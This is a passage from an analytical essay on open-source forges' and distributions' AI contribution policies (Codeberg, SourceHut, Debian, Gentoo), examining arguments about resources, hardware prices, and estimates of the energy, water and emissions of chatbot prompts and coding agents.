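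Most remedies for crawlers are technical, and SourceHut also had one before it changed its terms for projects. SourceHut's founder, DeVault (2025), quotes its robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may read. In it, SourceHut disallows "Anything used to feed a machine learning model" and threatens to block the networks of anyone who ignores the file.

### Should a forge limit AI or resource use?

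Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, wants GitHub to face more competition, including from associations like Codeberg. But in *Codeberg Divides* (2026), he argues that Codeberg wrote the wrong rule. He thinks it should write rules about spam and excessive resource use if those are its objections, or say openly that it wants no LLM involvement at all if that is its aim.

Ronacher also objects to the word "mostly". Ronacher could not say what percentage of various recent projects an LLM had written, and expects the rule to be hard to enforce. Moderators and the community will have to settle the details, and Ronacher thinks people with moderate views will leave. Developers need a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral, and a democratic vote doesn't guarantee either. There is some support for this concern, since 516 members voted, while the forge had more than 200,000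 registered accounts by November 2025.

Codeberg published informal guidelines with the announcement, and they answer part of the objection because they do take resource use into account:

- **Unlikely to be affected:** projects with an active community or a significant history from before LLMs, and maintainers who accept some generated contributions from others but don't otherwise use LLMs heavily.
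- **Discouraged but likely to be tolerated:** side projects and experiments that use few resources, and specialised tools or scripts that would probably never attract a community anyway.
- **Possibly unwelcome:** projects that agents create autonomously, projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs, projects closely tied to LLM tools, and projects whose storage or CI is much larger than the people involved could have created by hand. Users who send generated contributions to projects that forbid them are also on this list.

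Codeberg adds that it won't mass-delete projects or spend much time scanning for generated code. It will therefore probably keep a small generated script, but may remove a huge generated project with no users. This is fairly close to the rule about resources that Ronacher wanted.

A rule about resources alone is also harder to administer than it sounds, as Codeberg found. Its members decided on storage limits in May 2023, and it planned to introduce them in June 2024. The default is 750 MiB for a user's or organisation's repositories and another 1.5 GiB for packages, attachments and other large files. Technical problems delayed the limits. When Codeberg switched the system on in 2025, it left the limit at "unlimited" for a while, because many accounts were using far more space than expected and staff had to work out which deserved an exception.

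The amount of storage or CI a project uses doesn't show whether it is worth hosting. The same amount of CI might serve a program with thousands of users or one with none. A commercial host could charge for extra usage and let developers decide whether it is worth the price, but Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out selling extra storage or CI because the association wants to give every free-software project an equal chance. Codeberg therefore has to judge projects by something other than their owners' willingness to pay.

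Codeberg has excluded a whole category for this reason before. It stopped allowing mirrors that automatically copy projects from other hosts, because people who tried the forge and moved on left their mirrors running, and these took up more and more space. The precedent only partly supports Codeberg's case, because software can easily recognise an automatic mirror, but nobody can reliably measure how much of a program an LLM wrote.

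Ronacher's objection therefore still partly holds. The guidelines are informal, and the binding text doesn't mention resources. Heavy use of LLMs can make even a tiny project unwelcome, and Borisov points out that the clause makes no exception for generated code that a person has reviewed. If an agent mostly wrote a small, carefully tested library, its developer can't be sure whether Codeberg wants it.

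Codeberg could already deal with wasteful projects under its existing rules, which require people to ask before using large amounts of storage or CI and allow Codeberg to refuse service when it considers their usage unreasonable. Hosting costs could have justified enforcing those rules more strictly. To justify a new rule about AI, Codeberg has to rely on its other reasons, such as copyright and its wish to host software that people develop together.

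SourceHut came closer to the harsher policy that Ronacher thought might be preferable. Its ban applies to projects of any size, but users may still host copies of major outside codebases such as Linux, even though these accept AI-assisted work. That exception fits the staff's statement that their reasons are mainly political and ethical, since a rule designed to save storage would be unlikely to include it.

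### Few other projects mention prices

Codeberg's argument about hardware prices is unusual among open-source AI policies. The clearest other example is *Generative AI*, the policy of felix86, a small project whose software runs ordinary PC programs on computers with RISC-V processors, a newer and less common type. The policy bans generative AI from the project's code, artwork and discussions. One of its reasons is that generative AI harms consumers by raising the prices of memory, graphics cards, hard drives and RISC-V boards. It gives no figures and puts this reason at the end of a list that begins with copyright, but felix86's developers and users have an obvious interest in cheap boards.

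SourceHut mentions hardware prices in a single clause, complaining of "skyrocketing costs" for its own equipment and its users'. Asahi Linux lists hardware among the resources that AI wastes, but does not mention what other buyers pay for it. postmarketOS objects to the load that AI companies' crawlers put on open-source projects and the need for defences against them, rather than to hardware prices. Gentoo's original proposal did not mention memory or storage prices, and Yang and colleagues did not include hardware among the concerns they identified. Even makers of open-source hardware do not appear to have cited chip prices as a reason for an AI policy.

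One likely explanation is that most projects let their host buy the drives, and are shorter on reviewers' time than on storage. OMG! Ubuntu contrasts Codeberg on this point with Flathub, a Linux app store that had recently changed its policy because automated submissions were overwhelming its volunteer reviewers.

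## The case for permitting the tools despite their costs

People who defend AI tools in open-source projects often accept that data centres use a great deal of electricity and water. They argue that one programmer's use does very little environmental damage, that critics tolerate greater damage elsewhere, and that a software project is the wrong body to deal with the problem. A person can hold any of these views without the others. Matthias Geiger, who wanted Debian to ban LLM contributions, conceded that individual sessions use few resources. Raphaël Hertzog, who voted to permit them, would abolish LLMs if he could.

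### What one more use costs

In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum, a former Debian Project Leader, circulated a draft resolution that would allow AI-assisted contributions. The resulting debate accounts for all 67 messages in Debian's voting list archive for that month. One developer, Andrea Pappacoda, wrote that people who complain about AI object to what creating the technology does to free software, society and the environment, not to getting help from a tool.

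Theodore Ts'o, a long-time Linux kernel developer, replied on 20 February that some early estimates of the water an AI query uses seemed "half-baked", or were at least highly disputed. He compared the popular figure of a 16-ounce bottle (about 470 mL) with other estimates of 45 mL and 0.26 mL. The highest figure is about 1,800 times the lowest. He said one reason for the gap is that analysts disagree about how to count training, which happens only once.

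The more queries people send to a model before the company retires it, the smaller each query's share of the water used in training. If training takes *T* litres, each query takes another *m* litres, and people send *N* queries in total, the average query accounts for *T*/*N* + *m* litres. If training took a million litres, for example, each query's share would be 100 mL with ten million queries, but only 0.1 mL with ten billion.

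Ts'o added that if a company is going to train the model anyway, a developer who doesn't use it saves only *m*. He expected that to be in the millilitre range, whether the developer wanted a code review, help copying a patch from one version of a program to another, or even a vibe-coded program.

This is the right way to calculate the effect of one person's decision, but Ts'o's answer is probably too low for coding agents. Trey Hunner, in *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code*, estimates that a full day with an agent uses about 6.5 litres of water, including about 0.6 litres that isn't due to power generation. Even 0.6 litres would more than fill Ts'o's bottle. Agents make so many calls that a programmer can't learn much about a day's use from an estimate for a single query. Still, by Hunner's figures, 6.5 litres is only about 0.4% of the average American's daily water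 footprint.

The claim that companies "will train it anyway" is harder to defend. Companies train each model once, but they keep training new ones because they expect people to use them. No company will cancel a training run because one developer stops using LLMs, but some might if millions stop. The claim can therefore be true of each user's decision without being true of all users' decisions together. This is the best reply to Ts'o, and it holds even if a single query uses little water.

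The same reply applies to hardware. Companies order memory chips for the prompts they expect to serve, even though no single prompt makes anybody buy one. Ts'o, Hunner and Hertzog don't discuss hardware prices, so they leave Codeberg's complaint about its €3,700 drives unanswered.

Some people who refuse most uses of AI still think it matters how much it is used. In *A more nuanced view of LLMs*, Antoine Beaupré (2026) describes refusing to use models for Debian packaging, prose and nearly all code, partly to avoid being complicit in the worldwide hardware shortage. Yet Beaupré's logs show 98 prompts in 2026 up to late August, compared with 527 in 2024. Some were tests and others were desperate questions about a mail server. Beaupré also often asks for translations and synonyms, describing these as "low-token uses that seem pretty innocuous to me".

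A total ban applies equally to looking up a synonym and running an agent all day. If the objection is to resource use, there is a good case for a rule that distinguishes between them. Beaupré points out that the hardware shortage has made it nearly impossible to run small models on people's own computers, which might otherwise be an obvious compromise.

### Jeans, flights and test servers

Ts'o also thinks people underestimate the environmental impact of the other things they do. He cites estimates that a pair of jeans takes 4,000 to 10,000 litres of water, and mentions daily showers and the carbon dioxide from travelling to conferences and to see family. He then sarcastically suggests that Debian solve global warming by banning software whose maintainers fly around the world to conferences.

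The jeans comparison holds despite a lot of uncertainty about AI's water use. Even if every query used a 16-ounce bottle of water, the lower estimate for jeans would be enough for about 8,500 queries. At Hunner's figure of 6.5 litres a day, it would be enough for more than 600 days with a coding agent. Water use does more harm in some places than others, though, so neither calculation shows whether jeans or AI is worse for a particular river.

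Hunner makes a similar comparison for greenhouse gases. It starts from one heavy user's estimate of 1,300 Wh for a day with a coding agent, and assumes that data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive than the American average. The result is about 700 grams of carbon dioxide a day, or 1.6% of the average American's carbon footprint. Hunner sets this beside rough figures for other activities:

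| Activity | CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| One hour of Netflix | 50 g |
| Half a cup of Greek yogurt | 400 g |
| Five-minute shower | 700 g |
| One day with a coding agent | 700 g |
| Driving five miles in a petrol car | 1,500 g |
| Beef burger | 5,000 g |
| One-way flight from San Diego to Chicago | 400,000 g |

On these figures, the flight emits about as much as 570 days of using the agent. Hunner warns that the numbers are probably correct only within an order of magnitude. If the agent's figure were ten times too low and the flight's ten times too high, the flight would equal less than six days of use. The comparison with flying is therefore strong but not overwhelming, and the one with a shower could easily be reversed.

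Hunner's list is meant to help people decide which problems deserve the most attention, and Hunner would rather they ate less meat and dairy than worried about coding agents. Hunner explicitly rejects the argument that LLMs are harmless because people eat beef.

Two Debian developers had argued about comparisons like these in June 2025, in a thread about whether Debian should accept an offer of LLM access. Holger Levsen, who later wrote Proposal H, wanted to refuse on moral grounds. He said the companies stole from everyone and were "burning down our only planet faster".

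Ansgar Burchardt replied that conferences, cryptocurrencies and "rebuilding software just to observe that no changes happen" did this too, and that some of them might be less valuable than LLMs. The remark about rebuilding was pointed, because Levsen's email signature includes an address at Reproducible Builds, a project that tries to ensure that everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. This lets people check that nobody has tampered with the program they download, but testing whether a program is reproducible means building it more than once.

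Levsen replied that those things don't need "dozens of entire powerplants". Burchardt answered that planes need energy even though they don't run on electricity, and that data processing already needed several power plants before LLMs.

The developers compare different things. Ts'o compares individual items, such as a query and a pair of jeans. Levsen compares the whole AI industry with conferences and test builds. The industry is bound to look worse, because it serves a vast number of people outside Debian. Burchardt's reply compares industries with each other, which is fairer, but airlines and AI companies both mostly serve people who have nothing to do with Debian.

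Comparing Debian's LLM use with its travel would be more useful for deciding Debian's own rules. Debian counted 1,045 developers who could vote in August 2026. If all of them used a coding agent heavily every day of the year, they would emit about 270 tonnes of carbon dioxide at Hunner's rate, about as much as 330 people making a return trip from San Diego to Chicago. The real total is probably much lower, since some developers avoid the tools. So Debian's travel could plausibly emit as much as its developers' LLM use, or more, depending on how many of them fly and how far.

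Andrey Rakhmatullin suggested another comparison in reply to Ts'o. He observed that open-source and commercial developers, including Debian's, are adopting more CI and other quality-assurance tools and using more processor time to run them. This comparison is closer to the dispute than the one with jeans, because a project controls how often it runs its own tests. It also shows that programmers have long been willing to use electricity to save themselves work or catch mistakes.

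Rakhmatullin gave no figures, however, so the comparison shows only that the two activities are similar in kind. CI also has to test generated patches, so a project that accepts more of them may need more CI, and should count the extra testing among the resources used by AI.

Gentoo's users had a similar argument about compiling in 2024, after their distribution banned AI-generated contributions. In lyallp's forum thread *I saw a new article*, saturnalia0 pointed out that huge numbers of Gentoo computers use energy to compile software, and asked whether Gentoo should distribute precompiled programs instead. GalaxyNova wrote that Gentoo was "in no position to talk about energy usage". Another user, kgdrenefort, agreed that compiling takes resources but thought a simple AI request took far more than people realised.

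Neither GalaxyNova nor kgdrenefort offered a measurement. GalaxyNova guessed that compiling uses about as much energy per person as AI, because running a model at home also pushes the processor to its limit. This could be true for heavy users, since a desktop computer drawing 150 watts uses 1,200 Wh in eight hours of compiling, close to Hunner's estimate for a day with an agent. But a single chatbot request would use far less energy than a night of compiling, so kgdrenefort's reply was probably wrong.

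The better reply to all these comparisons is that a project can be consistent without permitting everything. It can cut down on both flights and LLMs. Critics may also think that conferences and tests are worth their emissions while LLMs are not, because conferences help hold a volunteer community together and reproducible builds make software safer, whereas an LLM mostly does work that people could do themselves.

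saturnalia0 applied the same test and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that energy use makes sense "as long as it's productive usage" and that code completion had made programming dramatically more productive. The comparisons can show that LLM use is a small or ordinary cost. They can't settle whether it is worth paying, and that depends mainly on how useful a developer finds the tools.

### Hertzog's vote

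In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) explains why someone who dislikes the AI industry might still vote to accept AI-assisted work. He published the post on 26 August, two days before voting closed.

Hertzog writes that if he had a magic wand he would make LLMs disappear, because he doesn't believe their benefits currently outweigh the costs of the AI race. If he were a politician, he would forbid new data centres unless their builders also provided enough renewable energy to cover the added consumption. He would also ban scraping for training data, require companies to document what they train on, and create ways for them to buy properly sourced material.

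Hertzog ranked Proposals B and D first. Nussbaum's Proposal B listed AI's environmental impact as a concern but allowed AI-assisted contributions on conditions such as disclosure and full personal responsibility. Proposal D allowed them on similar terms. Hertzog ranked F and H next, which discouraged LLMs without forbidding them, followed by E, the neutral statement that eventually won. He ranked G, A and C, the three proposals that restricted LLM use most, below "none of the above".

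This is less contradictory than it looks. A magic wand would remove everybody's LLMs, while a Debian ban would remove them only from work on Debian. A person can want the first and think the second is a bad bargain. Hertzog gives three reasons for thinking so:

1. Debian's statements have "a negligible impact on policy-makers". He cares about climate change but doesn't see how raising it in a Debian statement helps.
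2. Debian has grown by staying close to technical excellence and fairly far from politics, except in how it treats people.
3. A ban would cost Debian contributors. He expects some of the next generation to learn computing, and even Debian packaging, with the help of LLMs, and says some current developers would probably leave if they could no longer use them.

The claim about policy-makers is probably true, but many critics are trying to influence other projects. Matthew Vernon had written in February that Debian should take a clear stand against generative AI and "encourage other free software projects to do likewise". His reasons included the environmental effects of the rush to build data centres and the price of computer hardware. Ts'o doubted that this would work on projects such as the Linux kernel, which had already chosen their policies. But an undecided project might pay more attention.

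zerodogg (2026), a Debian user who develops a small program that Debian packages, compares a stand on LLMs to Debian's stand on free software. Debian can't stop people from using non-free programs either, but zerodogg thinks it makes a difference every day by putting its values first. This is a good answer to anyone who says that a project should act only if it can change the whole industry. Debian's commitment to free software, however, also gives people something to use. Someone who replaces a proprietary system with Debian runs less proprietary software, whereas someone who installs a Debian built without LLMs doesn't thereby use less electricity.

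The Debian Project Leader argued in March that refusing to engage with widely used tools doesn't make them disappear and only reduces the project's ability to shape their use. In *The proposed handling of LLM in Debian*, a discussion of this statement started by zerodogg, the user ehashman agreed, noting that Debian mostly distributes other people's software and lacks the people to rewrite whatever contains generated code. foolishowl replied that "friction would help" and that even token resistance was better than none.

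The Project Leader's argument would be stronger if the permissive proposals had used this influence to reduce energy use. Debian's ballot included rules about disclosure, confidential data, licensing and bulk changes, but Proposals B, D and E set no condition about energy, such as a preference for smaller models or for companies that publish their emissions. Hertzog came closer by suggesting that a later Debian statement discourage the use of LLMs from companies that behave unethically, though he wasn't sure that any good ones exist.

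Hertzog admits that his worry about losing contributors applies to both outcomes. The developer Antoine Le Gonidec resigned after the result. *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), a blog post that ridicules the decision to leave, quotes the resignation message. Le Gonidec's stated objection was to "fascist-backed technology", so a better argument about electricity would probably not have prevented the resignation. One resignation doesn't show that permitting LLMs drives away more contributors than banning them would, and Hertzog gives no numbers for the losses from a ban.

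To limit the damage, Hertzog wants every maintainer or team to be free to ban LLM-assisted work in the parts of Debian they look after. This could keep some people from both sides in the project, although it wouldn't satisfy a developer who objects to belonging to a project that accepts such work.

Ts'o went further, predicting that excluding all AI-generated work on copyright grounds would very likely make Debian irrelevant. That is plausible if the ban covers outside software such as the Linux kernel, which Debian can hardly do without. But Geiger's Proposal A, made months later, explicitly exempted outside projects and their patches, so Ts'o's prediction is a poor argument against it. The main practical risk of Proposal A was the loss of volunteers.

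Hertzog's ranking also weakens his claim that a climate statement is pointless. He preferred Proposal H to the neutral Proposal E because E failed to acknowledge the concerns about AI. He apparently saw some value in acknowledging them, provided that Debian didn't have to give up contributors to do it.

### Taxes instead of abstention

Hunner's more general reason for not relying on personal or project-level refusal is that climate change is a collective action problem, in which each person gets the benefit of an activity while everyone shares the damage from its emissions. Hunner prefers a carbon tax, or a cap-and-trade system in which governments limit total emissions and companies trade the right to emit.

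A carbon tax would make an AI company's electricity cost more if it came from fossil fuels. The company could switch to cleaner power, use less electricity, or charge its customers more. Programmers would then decide whether each use was worth the price, and nobody would need a separate rule for LLMs, flights or beef.

A carbon tax would probably affect the decisions of companies that run data centres much more than those of individual programmers. At a hypothetical rate of $200 a tonne, the tax on Hunner's figure of 700 grams would add about 14 cents to the cost of a day with a coding agent. Few professional programmers would stop using the agent because of that. But a company running a large data centre would pay the tax on all its emissions, and could save a lot of money by switching to cleaner electricity. This supports Hunner's view that pressure on companies and governments can achieve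 more than asking individual programmers to abstain.

Hunner doubts that such a tax will arrive soon, especially in the United States. Until then, Hunner recommends pressing AI companies to publish detailed emissions data, pressing politicians to tax emissions and subsidize solar power and batteries, and talking about climate change with colleagues and family.

The best reply is that waiting for governments is a poor plan if they aren't going to act. SourceHut's point about institutions applies, since a project of more than a thousand developers is an institution. Hunner's advice allows a statement like Proposal H, which is one way for colleagues to talk about the problem. The advice gives less support to a ban, because a ban requires people to abstain and puts no direct pressure on an AI company to disclose anything or buy cleaner power.

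Hertzog's proposed law would more directly address one of SourceHut's objections, that AI takes clean electricity other sectors need. This would be less of a concern if every new data centre had to be matched by enough new renewable supply.

Neither a carbon tax nor new solar farms would solve every problem. Hunner treats the strain on local grids as a separate matter, and compares data centres to the pig farms of eastern North Carolina, whose waste lagoons cause serious trouble for their neighbours. Those neighbours would still have a complaint even if the farms were a small part of the national total. Hardware prices would need a different remedy, because a data centre that runs entirely on renewable electricity still competes with Codeberg for drives.

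## How much energy and water AI-assisted programming uses

A short question to a chatbot uses about a quarter of a watt-hour. A request to a coding agent uses far more, but two estimates of the same agent's work can differ by a factor of 25, partly because companies publish so little about energy use. Anthropic, whose Claude Code appears in most of the agent estimates below, has released no figures for energy per prompt or per token, so outsiders have to work from token counts, prices and tests on other models.

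### What a figure per prompt includes

Google has published the most detailed figure for a commercial service. Elsworth and colleagues estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, the host computers 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead about 0.02 Wh each. Using a narrower method common in earlier work, which counted only the accelerators and only the most efficient tenth of data centres, the researchers got 0.10 Wh. Both are defensible estimates of the energy a prompt uses, although the first is 2.4 times the second.

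Google's researchers calculated the median by ranking the models behind the app by their average energy per prompt and taking the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt, rather than by ranking individual prompts. They avoided a mean because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Their figure is a fair description of an ordinary question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total. A coding agent's calls, with their very long inputs, resemble the high-energy prompts that have little effect on a median.

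This method also makes it harder to interpret Google's report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and most of the rest to better use of machines. But if Google moved ordinary questions to a smaller model, the median would fall sharply even if difficult prompts used as much energy as before.

Estimates of a prompt's carbon dioxide emissions depend on whether a company gets credit for the clean electricity it buys. Google counts that credit, which lowers its 2024 emissions to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour and the median prompt's to 0.03 grams. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the same prompt would account for about 0.09 grams, including a small amount from making the hardware.

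### Half a litre, 45 millilitres and 0.26 millilitres

Theodore Ts'o gave no sources for the three water figures he quoted to Debian's developers in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), but they are easy to trace. The smallest is Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt. The middle one comes from *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), Mistral AI's life-cycle study of its Large 2 model. The largest, a bottle of water, originated with Shaolei Ren's research group at the University of California, Riverside, but had changed a great deal by the time Ts'o quoted it.

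| Figure | What it describes | Water included |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mL | 10 to 50 responses from GPT-3, each 150 to 300 words | Cooling and power plants |
| 519 mL | One 100-word email from GPT-4 | Cooling and power plants |
| 45 mL | One 400-token response from Mistral's assistant | The whole supply chain, including making the hardware |
| 0.26 mL | The median Gemini text prompt | Cooling only |

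The first row is the Riverside group's published result, from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They assumed that a request to GPT-3 used 4 Wh in the server, multiplied this by the water that Microsoft's data centres evaporate per kilowatt-hour, and added the water that power plants consume to generate the data centre's electricity. At American averages, a request took 2.2 mL on site and 14.7 mL at power plants, or about 17 mL in all. The total ranged from 7 mL in Ireland to 48 mL in Washington State, where evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs raises the figure.

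The second row is from a 2024 Washington Post article. According to Fortune, the Post worked with the Riverside researchers and found that GPT-4 used 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email. An earlier estimate had put roughly that much water at ten to fifty responses. The figure per response rose because the energy estimate increased from 4 Wh to 140 Wh. At the Riverside group's American averages, 140 Wh corresponds to about 517 mL, so the method for converting energy into water had hardly changed.

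The 140 Wh figure was almost certainly much too high. Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, points out that the servers drew about 10 kW, so one email would have occupied an entire server for 50 seconds. Such servers actually handle many prompts at once. An OpenAI employee, hauntsaninja (2025), compared the price of generated text with the price of electricity in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*. At the time, OpenAI charged at most $10 per million output tokens from GPT-4o, a later model, or about 0.12 cents for a 120-token email. At a hypothetical 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 Wh would cost 1.4 cents, over ten times what the customer paid. A company can sell below cost, but it is unlikely to lose that much on electricity alone.

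Masley also tried to reconstruct how Ren arrived at 140 Wh. In his account, Ren took a measurement for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and scaled it up to the 1.8 trillion that GPT-4 reportedly had. According to the same reports, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion of them for each token, so the scaling should have been about fourfold, not 26-fold. This explanation fits Ren's public remarks, but Ren has not confirmed it. Ren told Sentient Media that the figure was the best possible estimate at the time. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley said that Ren no longer agrees with the figure, and that current models probably use about a thirtieth as much water per prompt. That would be about 17 mL, close to the Riverside group's original estimate.

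All three figures exclude training, so Ts'o was wrong to attribute part of the gap between them to different ways of counting it. Most of the 2,000-fold difference between 519 mL and 0.26 mL comes from the energy estimates, 140 Wh and 0.24 Wh, which differ by a factor of about 580. The remaining factor of 3.4 comes from different estimates of water use per kilowatt-hour, mainly because Google left out the water used by power plants.

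Ren objected strongly to that omission. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that Ren and another researcher, Alex de Vries-Gao, also criticised Google for comparing its median with other people's averages and for taking credit for clean-energy purchases. They are right that the comparison was unfair, because Google compared its 0.26 mL of cooling water with a Riverside figure of 50 mL that was mostly water used at power plants. The Riverside group's figure for cooling is 2.2 mL, about eight times Google's. But adding power-plant water at the American average brings Google's figure only to about 1 mL, which is still very little.

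Mistral's 45 mL is harder to put on the same basis because the company doesn't say how much of it went into making hardware. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, called Mistral's report the best data available but complained that it did not separate the energy for training from the energy for inference. Mistral reports that training the model and its first 18 months of use took 281,000 cubic metres of water, as much as about 6.2 billion responses at 45 mL each. The Riverside group did separate training from inference for GPT-3, and put training at about 5.4 million litres, as much as 320 million responses.

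Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that about 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond. 24matins' *L'empreinte hydrique de ChatGPT pourrait être très différente selon les calculs* (2026) explains that estimates differ mostly over whether to count the water used to generate the electricity. Altman's comparison also covers only chat queries, so programmers can learn little from it about how much water coding agents use.

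### Measuring a coding agent

*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) gives one of the first careful estimates for an agent, using logs from Claude Code. The logs record how many tokens of each kind every call used, but not the energy. Simon Couch, a software developer, therefore started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a query with 100,000 input tokens uses 40 Wh. To divide this between kinds of token, Couch assumed that energy use is proportional to Anthropic's prices. Compared with fresh input, output costs five times as much and rereading a token from the cache costs a tenth as much. The resulting estimates per million tokens were 1,950 Wh for output, 390 Wh for fresh input, 39 Wh for cached input and 490 Wh for storing new input in the cache.

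On these assumptions, Couch's median session of 24 calls and 592,000 tokens used 41 Wh, about as much as 140 chat prompts. A median working day, with two or three agents running at a time, used 1,300 Wh. Hunner adopted this daily figure, which equals 3.7% of the average American's daily electricity use.

Couch calls the method "napkin math", and prices reflect business strategy as well as cost. One check suggests the result isn't absurd. Couch's usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar spent. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue at the time would imply about 85 MW of power for all its inference. An Epoch AI researcher had estimated that power at more than 80 MW. Because that estimate is a minimum, the check is stronger evidence against a large overestimate than against a large underestimate.

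In August 2026 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather published a similar analysis, republished by Skeptical Science as *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks, Hausfather's 1,138 prompts to Claude Code led to more than 14,000 calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. The central estimate is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day, with a plausible range of about 70 to 330 kWh. Three methods gave results within that range, but their agreement adds limited support because one method was Couch's, another also derived energy from prices, and the central estimate again took the one-tenth ratio for cached tokens from Anthropic's price list.

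That ratio matters because agents mostly reread. Cached input made up about 96% of Hausfather's tokens, and only 0.4% were output. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, found nearly the same proportions in ten weeks of Claude Code use by one engineer. They then estimated the energy of that work in two ways:

- **EcoLogits**, an existing calculator, bases its estimate on output tokens and the time a response takes. It puts the ten weeks at about 10 kWh.
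- **The researchers' own model** also counts the energy needed to reread the cache. It puts the same work at about 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh.

The difference arises because, even with caching, the accelerator has to read the stored results for the whole conversation each time the LLM produces a token. One typical call in the engineer's logs had a context of about 154,000 tokens and produced 389, which required reading a token's stored results about 60 million times (389 × 154,000). The estimate for this call is 0.71 Wh with EcoLogits and 11.5 Wh with the researchers' model.

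The researchers are surely right that rereading the context uses energy. When they timed three open models, the time to generate each new token increased almost in direct proportion to the length of the context. The amount of energy is much less certain, because they calibrated their energy model on requests with 500 tokens of input, and these conversations were hundreds of times longer. Nobody has checked either estimate against measurements of energy use at Anthropic. The researchers themselves place their figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

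Dividing each estimate by its tokens separates disagreements about energy from differences in how much people use their agents:

| Estimate | Work | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | One median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Hausfather | Eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, using EcoLogits | Ten weeks | 1 billion | 10 kWh | 10 |
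| Vartziotis and colleagues, counting rereading | Ten weeks | 1 billion | 248 kWh | 250 |

Hausfather's median session used about 15 times as much energy as Couch's because it used many more tokens; their figures for energy per token are nearly the same. A figure such as "41 Wh per session" is therefore of little use without the number of tokens. The two rows for the engineer, by contrast, describe identical work.

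### One patch, worked through

The engineer's logs also provide a realistic basis for estimating how many tokens a small patch uses. They contain 746 requests that the agent acted on, with an average of five calls and 1.33 million tokens each. For a contributor who gets a small patch from one such request, this average is probably a slight overestimate. Although some of the engineer's requests were only questions, the average is still higher than the 835,000 tokens used by the median request to restructure code.

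Of the 1.33 million tokens, the servers read about 1.26 million from the cache and stored 65,000 there for the first time. The agent wrote about 4,900 tokens of code, commands and explanations. The low and high columns below show the two ten-week totals divided by 746, and the middle column shows the result of applying Couch's factors to the engineer's tokens. The emissions figures are based on the American average of 384 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the water figures on the Riverside group's American averages.

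| | Low (EcoLogits) | Middle (Couch's factors) | High (counting rereading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 13 Wh | 90 Wh | 330 Wh |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 5 g | 35 g | 130 g |
| Water on site | 7 mL | 50 mL | 180 mL |
| Indirect water | 42 mL | 280 mL | 1,040 mL |
| Total water | about 50 mL | about 330 mL | about 1,200 mL |

The low column is probably too low, because it leaves out the energy needed to read a very long context. The middle column is the most useful single guess, though its factors are only as reliable as the price list behind them. If it is about right, a patch from an agent uses a good part of a bottle of water. The popular figure, which was badly wrong for an email, is then the right order of magnitude for a patch.

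These amounts are small compared with what a household uses. Even the figures in the high column are only about 1.2% of an average American home's daily electricity use and about 0.2% of its daily indoor water use. A typical American car emits 130 grams of carbon dioxide in about half a kilometre. A thousand such patches would use about 330 kWh, or less than 12 days of one home's electricity. But a heavy user can consume much more. On the high estimate, the engineer's agent would use about 1,070 kWh in a working year, a tenth of a home's annual electricity use.

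Location can change the result as much as the energy estimate does. In the high case, emissions would fall to about 12 grams on Sweden's grid and rise to nearly 200 grams on Poland's. Water use would range from 20 mL in the low case with Texas's water factors to about 3.5 litres in the high case with Washington State's. Power plants and reservoirs would account for most of the 3.5 litres. Anthropic doesn't disclose which data centre serves a request, so the contributor can't choose one with lower emissions or water use.

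The contributor controls how long the conversation gets. Over a session, the cached input read in each round grew from about 70,000 tokens to 372,000, most of it left over from earlier tasks. If the engineer had started a new session for every task, the high estimate would have fallen by up to 61%, to about 130 Wh per request. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes have to look up information it had lost. Using a smaller model can save more. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's large Opus models need about ten times as much energy as its small Haiku model for the same number of tokens, although Haiku might need more attempts or fail.

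Rejected patches use energy too, so if an open-source project accepts only one in four generated patches, each accepted patch has used four times the energy in the table. The researchers therefore recommend judging agents by energy per completed task, but their logs don't record which tasks succeeded.

### Compiling, testing and writing by hand

Gentoo's users argued about how AI's energy use compares with that of compilation. A desktop computer that draws 150 watts while compiling would use as much electricity as the patch in about 5 minutes on the low estimate, 36 minutes on the middle one, and 2 hours 13 minutes on the high one. So compiling a small program probably uses less energy than having an agent patch it, while an overnight build uses more.

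The table leaves out tests that the agent runs on the contributor's machine. If a project's test suite takes half an hour on the same computer, each run uses 75 Wh. An agent that runs it three times uses 225 Wh on tests, more than twice the middle estimate for the model. A person would have run the tests too, but perhaps not as often. CI then repeats them on a server. In a project with a large test suite, the number of times the agent runs the tests may therefore affect energy use more than the model's efficiency does.

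Some people defend AI by comparing it with the emissions of a person doing the same work, as Robin Johnson did in Gentoo's debate. The result depends almost entirely on what one attributes to the person. Hausfather gives about 18 tonnes as the average American's annual greenhouse gas footprint and about 50 watts as the power of a laptop. Suppose that a programmer needs an hour to write the patch by hand:

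- If that hour carries its share of everything the programmer emits in a year, including food, heating and travel, it accounts for about 2,050 grams. The agent's 5 to 130 grams look tiny beside this.
- If it carries only the laptop's electricity, it accounts for about 19 grams. The agent then does better on the low estimate and worse on the other two.

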